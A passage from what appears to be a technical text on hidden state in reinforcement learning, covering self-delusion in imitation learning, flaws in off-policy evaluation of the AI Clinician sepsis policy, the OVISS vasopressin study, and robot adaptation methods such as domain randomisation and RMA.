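The same mistake can appear in generated text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly claims to serve cheeseburgers and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu. They expect little harm if the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear, because that evidence outweighs the false claim.

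Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, connect self-delusion to *latching*, in which a copied policy keeps repeating its last action. For example, a car may start to turn and then drive in circles. They varied the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback in the lever game. Small changes could switch a model trained only on records from finding the best lever to still repeating a random one after 2,000 pulls. The odds suggest that the change is so abrupt because the model stops repeating a wrong lever only if the feedback outweighs the false evidence from its own pulls. That evidence is weaker when the expert makes more mistakes, and the records-only model did succeed in more cases with a less reliable expert.

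### When interaction cures the problem

A learner can avoid self-delusion if it trains on the consequences of its own actions. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the model chooses an action, then the expert reveals what they would have done. Training moves the model towards the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the model's choice. Since the model's past choices no longer depend on the hidden fact, it learns to ignore them as evidence and rely on their consequences instead.

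Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can sometimes do without an expert to answer its questions by practising in the environment and comparing its complete behaviour with the recorded demonstrations. In their simulated control tasks, memory helped learners that practised but made learners that only copied records perform worse. Engineers often rely on this kind of practice when a teacher in a simulator sees more than its pupil.

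Practice can work only if the observations eventually reveal what the expert knew. A car that misses a stop sign can infer it from other cars slowing down, but not on an empty road. In the lever game, feedback that is wrong half the time gives the learner no information, so no method can succeed. The hidden fact must also last long enough for the learner to build up evidence about it, which is impossible if it changes at every step and affects only one observation.

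Early mistakes must be recoverable too. A learner that doesn't yet know what the expert knows will sometimes choose wrongly, however well it has trained. Pulling the wrong lever a few times has little effect on the total reward over 2,000 rounds, but a car may reach the junction before it has seen another car brake, and a mistake there may be impossible to undo.

Recorded demonstrations can't fully replace practice. Suppose the expert in a recording opened the left box and the model chooses the right one. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after that choice. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened the right box doesn't solve this, because the prize was probably in a different place. A larger collection of recordings has the same problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what the expert knew, but they leave open how to build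 these into training.

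## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Sepsis treatment combines most of the problems described so far. Sepsis is an infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Doctors try to keep the blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best amounts and timing are still uncertain. Instruments measure only part of a patient's condition, doctors learn whether the patient survives only days or weeks after a dose, and they choose doses partly for reasons missing from the databases. Hospitals keep large records of these treatment decisions, so researchers have tried to use the records to learn how to make better decisions.

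### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known attempt, a program called the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained 500 candidate models on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and chose among them using the rest. They then tested the chosen model on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States.

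Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. For each step they collected 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar readings, and each group served as one state. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, including none, which gave 25 possible actions. The reward at the end of the record was 100 if the patient survived and -100 if the patient died, with no reward at earlier steps. They discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step.

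The program treated the 750 groups as if they were the states of an MDP. It counted how often each action led from one state to another, then computed the policy with the highest return. The training data contain only about ten steps on average for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action. Many combinations are much rarer, so the researchers removed transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

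A single reward after as many as 18 decisions makes credit assignment hard. Critics wanted to reward the program for achieving a healthy blood pressure instead, because blood pressure responds quickly to treatment. Komorowski and colleagues defended the late reward, arguing that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can still worsen long-term survival.

They also knew that the records show only part of a patient's condition, and described the MDP as an approximation. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which uses sepsis as its running example, explains that whole patient histories are unwieldy, so researchers often summarise them in fewer variables. To check the Markov property, Komorowski and colleagues measured how long patients stayed in each state. If the chance of leaving is the same at every step, the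 number of patients who remain falls exponentially, and it did so in virtually every state. But this tests only when patients leave a state, not where they go next. A state that mixed patients who will probably recover with patients who will probably die would pass, as long as both kinds left at the same rate.

In the final test, the estimated value was 56.9 points for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations.

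### How an estimate from records can flatter a policy

The points can be roughly converted into death rates. The Boston records average about 14 steps. Over 14 steps, a patient who survives contributes 100 × 0.99¹³, or about 88 points, and a patient who dies subtracts the same amount. In the test data, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. If those records were about as long, the doctors' treatment should be worth 88 × (0.836 − 0.164), or about 59 points, which is close to the reported 56.9. By the same calculation, 84.5 points corresponds to a mortality of about 2%.

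The estimate would mean preventing seven deaths in eight, and it is much more likely to be wrong than right. Komorowski and colleagues wrote only that even a small reduction in mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for ten to fifteen years.

The estimate comes from *weighted importance sampling*, a common method of off-policy evaluation. Each patient's record gets the weight

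w = Πₜ π_AI(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

where Π multiplies over all the steps, and the policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns. Records in which the doctors did what the program would have done count heavily, and the others count for little.

For the evaluation, the AI Clinician took its preferred action with probability 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 among the other 24. Suppose doctors choose its preferred action 30% of the time and a particular other action 10% of the time. Each time they take the preferred action, the record's weight in the estimate is multiplied by 3.3, but each time they take the other one, it is multiplied by 0.004, a factor about 800 times smaller. In the test data, doctors gave roughly the recommended amount of fluid 36% of the time. If agreement at one step were unrelated to agreement at the next, fewer than one 14-step record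 in a million would match throughout. The estimate must therefore rest on a small number of records, mostly short ones or ones in which the doctors and the program kept agreeing for the same reason, such as a patient who never needed either drug.

The published figures are what one would expect if a few survivors carried nearly all the weight, though they don't prove it. Komorowski and colleagues recalculated the value on 2,000 random resamplings of the test data, and half of the results fell between 84.3 and 87.7. A survivor whose record has 18 steps, the maximum, contributes 84.3 points, and one with 14 steps contributes just under 87.8.

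The patients who match are not a random sample either. In the earlier hospital example, nine in ten of the patients who didn't get the helpful drug were mild cases. If severity isn't recorded, weighted importance sampling evaluates the policy "never give the drug" by the survival rate of the untreated patients, so it estimates 77% survival instead of the true 65%. If the doctors faced the same choice three times during each stay, only one in 730 of the patients who were never treated would be severe, and the estimate would rise to 80%.

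In 2019, Jeter and colleagues reported that, in real sepsis data, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the evaluation method keeps only the healthiest patients when it scores such a policy. They argued that this can't explain the score of their own program, the AI Clinician, because the program recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter's team had used only 5,366 patients and a different model.

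The explanation of the no-drug result is right, but it also shows how badly the method can fail. Although the AI Clinician clearly wasn't just recommending no treatment, patients whose care matches a policy that does recommend drugs can also be unusually healthy for their recorded state.

Low mortality among patients whose doses matched the learned policy's recommendations is weak evidence that the policy is good. A patient who needs no vasopressor and gets none counts as a perfect match and usually survives. Very sick patients get large doses, so the gap between the given and recommended doses can also be large. Mortality could therefore rise with the gap even if the dose had no effect on survival.

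In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described simulating 2.5 million patients with their learned model under the doctors' policy. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the records, so the model reproduces the mortality seen under the doctors' own choices. A model can do this and still get the effects of treatments wrong if the doctors' choices depended on information missing from the records.

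The researchers also argued that the program recommends only actions that doctors take fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommendation. But in the other 237, at most 5% did, and the records contain the least evidence about those recommendations. They didn't claim that the program was ready for patients, and they called off-policy evaluation a very difficult problem.

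### Doses paired with their own effects

The four-hour steps introduced an error that more patients would not remove. Komorowski and colleagues averaged repeated measurements within each step, and the action was the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the same four hours. The state that should come before the action therefore includes readings from after it. (The 48 variables even include the fluids and vasopressors received.)

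Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 at eight o'clock. At nine a nurse starts a vasopressor, and the pressure immediately rises to 75 and stays there. Without the drug it would have stayed at 55.

| Reading used as the state | State | Next state | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the four hours of the dose, 8:00 to 12:00 | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Last reading before those four hours, at 8:00 | 55 | 75 | +20 |

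Averaging hides three quarters of the drug's effect and links the treatment to the wrong state. The program learns what happens after a patient with a blood pressure of 70 receives a vasopressor, but a doctor who consults it at eight o'clock has a patient whose pressure is 55.

The program learns about a pressure of 55 from other patients, and what it learns can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 patients start at 55 and receive a vasopressor, which works for 80 of them. Those 80 enter the data with an average pressure of about 70. The only treated patients left in the state "55" are the 20 for whom the drug did nothing, so vasopressors seem useless when the pressure is lowest.

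*Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper by Tang and colleagues, examines how temporal misalignment affects sepsis policies. The original AI Clinician study had tested a related problem, which is that databases list a laboratory result at the time of the blood sample, before doctors could have known it. When Komorowski and colleagues moved the slow tests four hours later, the estimated value barely changed, at 85.1. This is only partly reassuring, because blood pressure responds much faster than those tests and remained in the same window as the dose. The estimate was also already close to the highest possible value, so it had little room to change.

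The length of a step also changes what an action means. Each step is labelled by its highest vasopressor dose, so ten minutes at a high dose gets the same label as four hours at that dose. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compares steps of one, two, four and eight hours using the same procedure, except that each length has its own set of dose levels. In their reply to Jeter, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise between the available data and the need to model sudden changes.

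Real treatment decisions don't follow a fixed schedule. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested policies in a simulated trial, where researchers can run the finished policy and see how it performs. Policies trained on data divided into equal time steps adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. The usual evaluation from records could not detect this weakness if researchers had divided the evaluation data into the same steps. The paper warns that such falsely optimistic results could be used to justify a clinical trial too early, and recommends keeping the natural intervals in the data.

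### Reasons missing from the record

Doctors sometimes withdraw treatment from a dying patient because more of it would be futile. In the data, the drugs stop and then the patient dies, so if the reason isn't recorded, a program trained on the data will overestimate how much the drugs help patients survive. Unrecorded severity has the opposite effect and makes the drugs look harmful, as in the hospital example. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, and the records can't show how much of that advice reflects a real benefit and how much reflects the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients.

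Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove these patients by excluding anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them at the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours. This meant inferring the doctor's reason for stopping the drug from what happened afterwards. The rule misses patients who died later, and it may also remove some who died because someone stopped the drug too early, a mistake a treatment policy ought to learn from.

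Unrecorded reasons for treatment decisions also came up in the dispute with Jeter. Jeter's team had published the chart of a patient whose blood pressure stayed at about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues replied that external factors were the most probable explanation. They were probably right, but such factors could also explain the treatment of many less conspicuous patients in their own data.

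Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a later study that involved several of the same researchers, defined four decisions that seem plainly dangerous. They then counted how often doctors had made them in the Boston data:

| Decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
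| Highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

Doctors made one of these decisions at about 2.2% of recorded time points, and the original AI Clinician recommended them slightly less often. Festor and colleagues retrained the program with a 30-point penalty for each one. The new version still recommended them at 1.9% of time points, 12% less often than the doctors but only 6% less often than the original program.

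Doctors left more than half of these very low pressures untreated, which is unlikely to have been a mistake. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill by other measures, and suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. They also mention patients with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage, who may need an abnormally high pressure. Some end-of-life patients also remained in the data. Some of the "unsafe" decisions were therefore probably correct for reasons the data don't contain, and in those cases the penalty teaches the program to avoid correct treatment.

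The study did not compare what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions, because that would again have required off-policy evaluation. It estimated the overall value of each policy as 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the safer one and 0 for the doctors. If survival still added 100 points and death still subtracted 100, a value of 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died, whereas about a fifth died in the original Boston data.

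Records may also contain little information about what the drugs do. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) found that adding the clinicians' actions barely improved predictions of how the disease would progress. This could happen even if the treatments work. If doctors gave the same dose to every patient with the same readings, the readings would already predict the dose, and knowing the dose would add nothing. A program that recommends something different has to learn from similar patients who received different treatments. Where doctors are consistent, such patients are rare, and they may have been treated differently for a reason the records don't show.

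### The case for detailed records: vasopressin

OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock), a study published in *JAMA* in 2025, gives better support for learning from records. It concerns a single decision, when to add the hormone vasopressin for patients already receiving noradrenaline, the usual first vasopressor. According to The Bottom Line's critical appraisal, *OVISS*, the researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients from California hospitals and validated it on 10,845 others, including patients from three outside datasets. The policy received 14 measurements every hour, along with the patient's baseline characteristics, and could start vasopressin or wait.

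The learned policy recommended starting vasopressin more often and earlier than doctors did. It typically recommended starting at a noradrenaline dose of 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute and four hours after the onset of shock, compared with 0.37 micrograms and five hours for the doctors. Among patients who received vasopressin, those who started it when the policy recommended had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). This result comes from a regression on actual deaths, so it doesn't depend on weighted importance sampling alone, unlike the AI Clinician's 84.5 points.

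The Bottom Line argues that such a program can combine inputs that change over time more flexibly than an ordinary observational study, and can therefore infer causes better and avoid confounding. The argument has some merit. Suppose a doctor starts vasopressin because lactate, a sign of poor circulation, has been rising for three hours. A study that recorded lactate only on admission would be confounded, whereas hourly values would let researchers compare patients whose lactate followed the same course.

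The argument works only for things that somebody measured and recorded. Doctors may also look at an ultrasound of the heart, the response to extra fluid, how fast colour returns to a pressed fingertip, or changes within the hour, all of which The Bottom Line lists as missing from the program's input. A more flexible model can't adjust for them, though the recorded variables may carry some of the same information.

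OVISS reports how strong a hidden confounder would need to be, using a measure called the *E-value*:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

R is the ratio of the two groups' risks, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1. For a common outcome such as death from septic shock, R is usually approximated by the square root of the odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 0.81 gives an R of about 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor could explain the entire result if it was associated with both the timing of the drug and the risk of death by a ratio of 1.46 each, beyond the effects of the recorded variables. A ratio of 1.27 would be enough to move the weaker end of the confidence interval to no effect. In the hospital example, severe patients were nine times as likely to receive the drug and at least two and a half times as likely to die. Bedside signs probably add much less than that once lactate and organ-failure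 scores are known, but a ratio of 1.3 or 1.5 is not hard to reach.

The choice of reward is another weakness. Each hour of survival added one point and death subtracted 20, so apart from some smaller bonuses, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44. When the researchers gave equal weight to the parts of the reward other than death, the program no longer found a policy that scored better than the doctors.

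Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, thinks OVISS shows that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier, but not that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Her conclusion about timing assumes that there is no confounder of the size just described. Previous randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in mortality, although they didn't test a start time tailored to each patient.

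### Other wards and randomised trials

A policy also has to work on data from places other than those it learned from. Komorowski and colleagues ran the AI Clinician's final test on data from many hospitals, but had to exclude 331 of 459 intensive care units, largely because their records had too little information on drugs and fluids. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where many of the crucial early decisions are made, and asked whether the data there are adequate for such a program. A likely difficulty is that a patient who arrived an hour ago has few readings. The missing values among the 48 variables then have to be estimated, and patients in very different conditions can be assigned to the same state.

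In the published studies described here, researchers used existing records to study the AI Clinician, its safer version and OVISS, and did not randomly assign patients to any of the learned policies. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly, and The Bottom Line calls for prospective validation of OVISS before anyone infers a causal link.

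If the AI Clinician really cut mortality from 16% to 2%, as estimated, a trial with a few dozen patients in each group could confirm it. A fall of two percentage points would still save many lives, but detecting it would take at least 2,700 patients per group, calculated with the same formula as for the slow radiator.

Such a trial would test the doctors and the program together, because doctors can ignore or adapt the program's advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI advice affects clinicians' decisions. Doctors at the bedside can see some of the variables that the program lacks, so they may catch some of its errors. But if they often override it, even a successful trial would provide little evidence about the policy itself.

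## Hidden physical conditions between simulator and robot

Sepsis researchers have to learn from doctors' existing records, but robot designers can train a policy in a physics simulator. The simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking anything, and the simulator stores the true value of every quantity it uses. When the designers move the policy to a real robot, the floor, load and motors differ from the simulated ones, and often no sensor measures the difference.

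A robot's motor may have lost a tenth of its strength through wear, while the simulator assumes a new motor. The motor stays weak all day, and the robot's observations don't include motor strength. Floor friction and the weight of a load are hidden in the same way. All three belong to the state because they affect what each action does, so the robot faces a POMDP even if it measures every joint perfectly. A faulty sensor can also stay faulty for a whole run, but it changes what the robot observes instead of how it moves.

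A simple simulator gives each of these quantities one fixed value. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for checking the value, and the policy learns actions that suit only that value. If the robot's motor is worn, each push then falls a little short. The Physical Atari policies probably had the same problem on their second robot.

Hidden conditions are also easy to mistake for changing rules or randomness. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the example of a pump that gradually loses efficiency, which makes the environment's rules seem to drift. Several robots with slightly different wear look like a single robot that behaves at random.

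### Adding defects to simulated robots

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, added such defects to four simulated tasks. In one, a cart must swing a pole upright, and in the others, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid must walk. Two of the strongest learning programs of the time, D4PG and DMPO, trained for 30,000 episodes per run, with five runs for each setting.

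In one experiment, D4PG learned each task without defects, and the researchers then changed physical properties such as the pole's length or the ground's friction. The trained policy often failed completely. In another experiment, the physics changed between training episodes, and learning was slower when the values varied over a wider range. Some of these changes were random, and others imitated a part wearing out and being replaced, with a value that drifted in one direction and then jumped back.

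The researchers also simulated two kinds of sensor fault. A stuck sensor repeats its last reading for some time, and a dropped sensor sends a default value. Both lowered the final scores considerably, but brief faults did less harm when the sensor was stuck, presumably because the last reading was still close to the true value. Scores also fell quickly as delays to actions or observations grew. Reward delays had to be much longer before they lowered scores, except in the humanoid task.

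Finally, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined the defects at three levels. In the easy version, observations and actions were each three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors had a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping out, for one step at a time, and the pole's length varied by up to 10%. In the hard version, the first two delays were nine steps, faults were ten times as likely and lasted ten steps, and the pole could be anything from half to 2.3 times its normal length. All versions also added noise and irrelevant inputs. The table gives D4PG's average scores, out of a possible 1,000:

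| Task | No defects | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO did worse than D4PG in all four easy versions, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to 1. The researchers had chosen easy settings that left scores close to the best possible when they applied each defect separately, so the lower scores came largely from combining the defects.

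These numbers don't show how much of the loss was due to hidden physics. Even the easy version gave the agent a total delay of six steps, because delays in observing and acting add up. The humanoid's "easy" setting also raised joint damping to six to eight times its usual level. Both programs were ordinary learning algorithms with no special method for handling hidden conditions, so the table is best read as a baseline from 2020.

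### Training on many floors

The simplest repair is *domain randomisation*, which means drawing new physical values for each simulated run. Suppose a robot has to walk across a floor in ten stretches. Half of the floors are wet, and the robot can't see which. On a dry floor, it earns 1 point for each stretch it walks fast. On a wet floor, if it walks fast, it falls at once, loses 50 points and the run ends. Walking slowly earns 0.4 points per stretch on either floor and lets the robot detect whether its feet slip.

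| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | −50 | −20 |
| Always slow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow first, then fast if the feet don't slip | 9.4 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Told in advance whether the floor is wet | 10 | 4 | 7 |

A policy trained only on dry floors learns to walk fast and falls on the first wet one. If the simulator includes both kinds of floor, a memoryless policy learns to walk slowly everywhere. This is safe, but on every dry floor it scores 6 points less than walking fast would. A policy with memory can do nearly as well as one that is given the floor type, because it can detect from a single slow stretch whether the floor is wet.

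The share of wet floors the designer includes in training also matters. If fewer than one simulated floor in ten is wet, the memoryless policy does best by always walking fast, and it will fall on every wet floor. A policy with memory still learns to test the floor first if at least about one floor in ninety is wet.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI combined randomisation with memory in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained a policy only in simulation, then used it to control a real five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the turns. Turning the faces is hard because a real cube has friction, bends slightly and may jam when one face is out of line. Cube models vary greatly in how much misalignment they tolerate.

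Akkaya and colleagues widened the simulator's range of conditions as training progressed, and found clear signs that the memory of the policy's LSTM adapted to the conditions during a trial. They still needed a good simulator despite the randomisation. The same commands initially moved the real and simulated fingers to visibly different positions, and performance improved significantly after the researchers modelled the tendons more accurately.

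### Inferring the conditions from half a second of motion

A second solution uses a separate network to infer the hidden conditions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built one in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. The A1 has no camera. Its policy receives 30 numbers that describe the robot's joints, its tilt and which feet touch the ground.

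Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the policy also receives privileged information in the form of 17 hidden values e, which cover the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. One network, μ, compresses them into a description z of eight numbers, and the policy π uses this description to choose an action:

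z = μ(e)

a = π(x, previous action, z)

where x is the robot's own measurements. The two networks learn together by reinforcement learning, so z comes to contain whatever helps the robot walk.

A real robot can't measure e, so the second phase trains an *adaptation module*, φ, to estimate z from the last 50 measurements and actions, or half a second of motion:

ẑ = φ(last 50 measurements and actions)

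The simulator contains the true z, so the module can be trained to reduce the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖² between its estimate and the true value. If a foot slips or a leg carries extra weight, the joints don't move as the policy commanded, and the module learns to estimate z from these discrepancies.

During this phase the robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are very poor at first. If it walked with the true values, the data would contain only smooth walking, and the module wouldn't learn what to do after its own mistakes.

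Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, with conditions slightly outside the training range:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation alone | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 physical values directly | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Adjusts z by trial and error in the new conditions | 41.7% |

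RMA closes about 80% of the gap in success rate between a policy trained with randomisation alone and one given full knowledge of the conditions. The policy with full knowledge still fails almost a quarter of the time, so hidden values aren't the main reason for RMA's remaining failures in this test.

Estimating the 17 values worked less well than estimating nothing. A heavy load and weak motors can both make the legs lag, so half a second of motion may not show which is responsible. RMA can work without identifying the cause, as long as both need the same correction. The comparison puts the trial-and-error method in the last row at a disadvantage, because the simulated conditions changed about once a second on average, too fast for it to keep up.

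The researchers also tried giving the history directly to a single policy. This led to unnatural walking and poor results in simulation, and the robot's computer could run the larger network only ten times a second. With two networks, the policy can act 100 times a second while the module updates its estimate ten times a second.

### The A1 on sand and stairs

The policy then controlled the real robot without further training. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on an oily plastic sheet, 80% on piles of cement and pebbles, and 70% on the stairs of a hiking trail. The module's estimate changed within moments of the robot reaching the oil and stayed changed after the robot regained its rhythm, because the floor was still slippery.

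The indoor tests used only five trials per condition, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. Still, some differences from other controllers were large. The manufacturer's controller couldn't cross uneven foam, and RMA could carry up to 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest load in its training. With the module switched off and a load of more than 8 kilograms, the robot rarely fell but didn't move forward.

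Hidden state is relatively easy to handle in this problem, for three reasons that don't apply to a sepsis program. Friction and load affect the joints almost immediately, so they soon show up in the observations. They also change slowly compared with the half second the module needs, and a walking robot can usually recover from one bad step.

More surprisingly, the robot coped with sand and stairs, which its simulator didn't contain. Sand probably affects a leg much as some mixture of slippery ground, extra weight and weak motors would, so the module could respond sensibly to sand without having trained on it. An agent trained in a simulated room without a window couldn't prepare for an open window in this way.

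Some failures came from sudden drops on the stairs and rocks that blocked several legs. The robot's last half second of motion contains no information about a step it hasn't reached, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that a truly reliable walking robot also needs a camera.

### When a student can't copy its teacher

RMA's module learns to reproduce a description of the hidden conditions. Another common method is to copy actions instead. A *teacher* policy first learns with privileged information, then a *student* policy that has only the robot's sensors learns to imitate it. This is usually much easier than learning from camera images by trial and error, but the teacher's actions may depend on information the student can't infer from its sensors.

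In the floor example, the teacher walks fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones from the first step. All floors look the same to the student at the start, and the teacher walks fast on half of them, so the student copies the teacher as accurately as it can by walking fast half the time. It averages 9.7 points on dry floors and −23 on wet ones, or about −6.7 overall, which is worse than the 4 points it would earn by walking slowly on every floor.

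Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a condition under which exact copying is possible:

P(a | teacher's observation, student's observation) = P(a | student's observation)

where a is the teacher's action. Once we know what the student observes, the teacher's extra information must make no further difference to what the teacher does. For a student with memory, the whole history takes the place of its current observation. The condition fails if two situations give the student the same history but the teacher acts differently in them. More demonstrations can't fix this.

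Sometimes the student could get the missing information, but only by doing something the teacher never does. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student starts in the middle and sees only one square in each direction, so its view is the same everywhere until it gets close to an end. Across those identical views, the teacher goes left as often as right, so a student that copies it moves at random. If each end is ten squares away, the student takes 81 steps on average to see one, whereas walking steadily in either direction would take nine.

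*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a method that lets the student explore where the demonstrations don't help. Because the expert never explores, the designer has to assume how heavily to penalize exploration.

Other methods change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains both policies together and lowers the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's. Mammadov and colleagues object that this penalty alters the task and that the method is sensitive to the penalty's size. Their method, RAIL, limits the information the teacher can use. One network converts the teacher's observations into a description, another does the same for the student's, and training makes the two descriptions match at each moment. Information that only the teacher has can't appear in both, so training tends to remove it.

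The policy learns from the teacher's description, but its rewards aren't used to train the two networks. If they were, the networks would learn to include the private information again, because it increases reward. In one test, the teacher can see every neighbouring square of a grid, while the student can see only the three in front of it. An ordinary teacher gains no reward by turning to look around, so the student never learns to do it. Mammadov and colleagues report that RAIL beat strong alternatives in several environments, all simulated.

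For some tasks, the student can receive a plan before it starts. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes a robot that pulls objects out of a pile while its own arm may block the view. The student receives its recent observations along with a plan based on the initial scene. The plan doesn't change during the attempt, so an unexpected push can make it outdated.

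Privileged information can also go to a value network instead of a teacher. Many algorithms train a policy together with a network that estimates the return, and the robot needs only the policy after training, so the value network can take the true state as input. On the robot's first stretch, it would learn that walking fast is worth 10 on a dry floor and −50 on a wet one, while walking slowly and then responding to the floor is worth 9.4 and 4. The policy has no information about the floor, so it learns from the averages, −20 and 6.7, and correctly starts slowly. Copying the teacher fails in the same situation because it averages the teacher's actions instead of their values.

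The value network also needs the policy's memory as an input. On a dry floor, a policy whose memory already contains information about the grip will speed up, but one without that information may not, so the return depends on the memory as well as the floor.

### The epistemic POMDP

A policy can face hidden state even if its sensors miss nothing. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. Each zoo provides a map that shows exactly where the otters are, so the task is fully observable. The robot can follow the map or look through the window of every enclosure, and looking through the windows works 95% of the time. It can learn to read all the training maps perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in training. But if it misreads more than one new map in twenty, looking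 through the windows would work better.

The robot sees the whole map, but many ways of reading maps fit the training zoos, and it doesn't know which is correct. More training zoos would help, but a better camera wouldn't.

Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" refers to the agent's limited knowledge. Let D be the evidence from training and P(M | D) the probability that the true environment is the MDP M. At the start of each episode, chance picks one M, which stays the same until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. A policy's expected return is

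J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is its return in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the return to expect in the real environment, as long as the agent's initial assumptions about possible environments are correct.

An experiment tested the idea with pictures of clothing. The agent has to name the item, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose it gives a new picture an 80% chance of showing a shirt and a 20% chance of showing a coat, and an episode lasts at most 20 guesses. An ordinary algorithm treats the task as an MDP, so it says "shirt" every time. It loses 20 points when the item is a coat, so its average loss on such pictures is 4 points. Switching to "coat" after one mistake reduces the average loss to 0.2 points.

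The best memoryless policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, so here it guesses "shirt" two times in three. Its average loss is 0.8. In the experiment, DQN performed as well in training as versions that guessed at random or eliminated labels after a mistake, but on new pictures it repeated its wrong guesses and did worse than they did.

The best policy under this kind of uncertainty may choose actions that aren't the best in any single environment, as when the zookeeper looks through the windows. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to every decision isn't a reliable substitute, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is about the situation.

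Domain randomisation also trains an agent under uncertainty about its environment. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the method's success, although the range of frictions and loads the designer chooses needn't match what the agent is unsure about.

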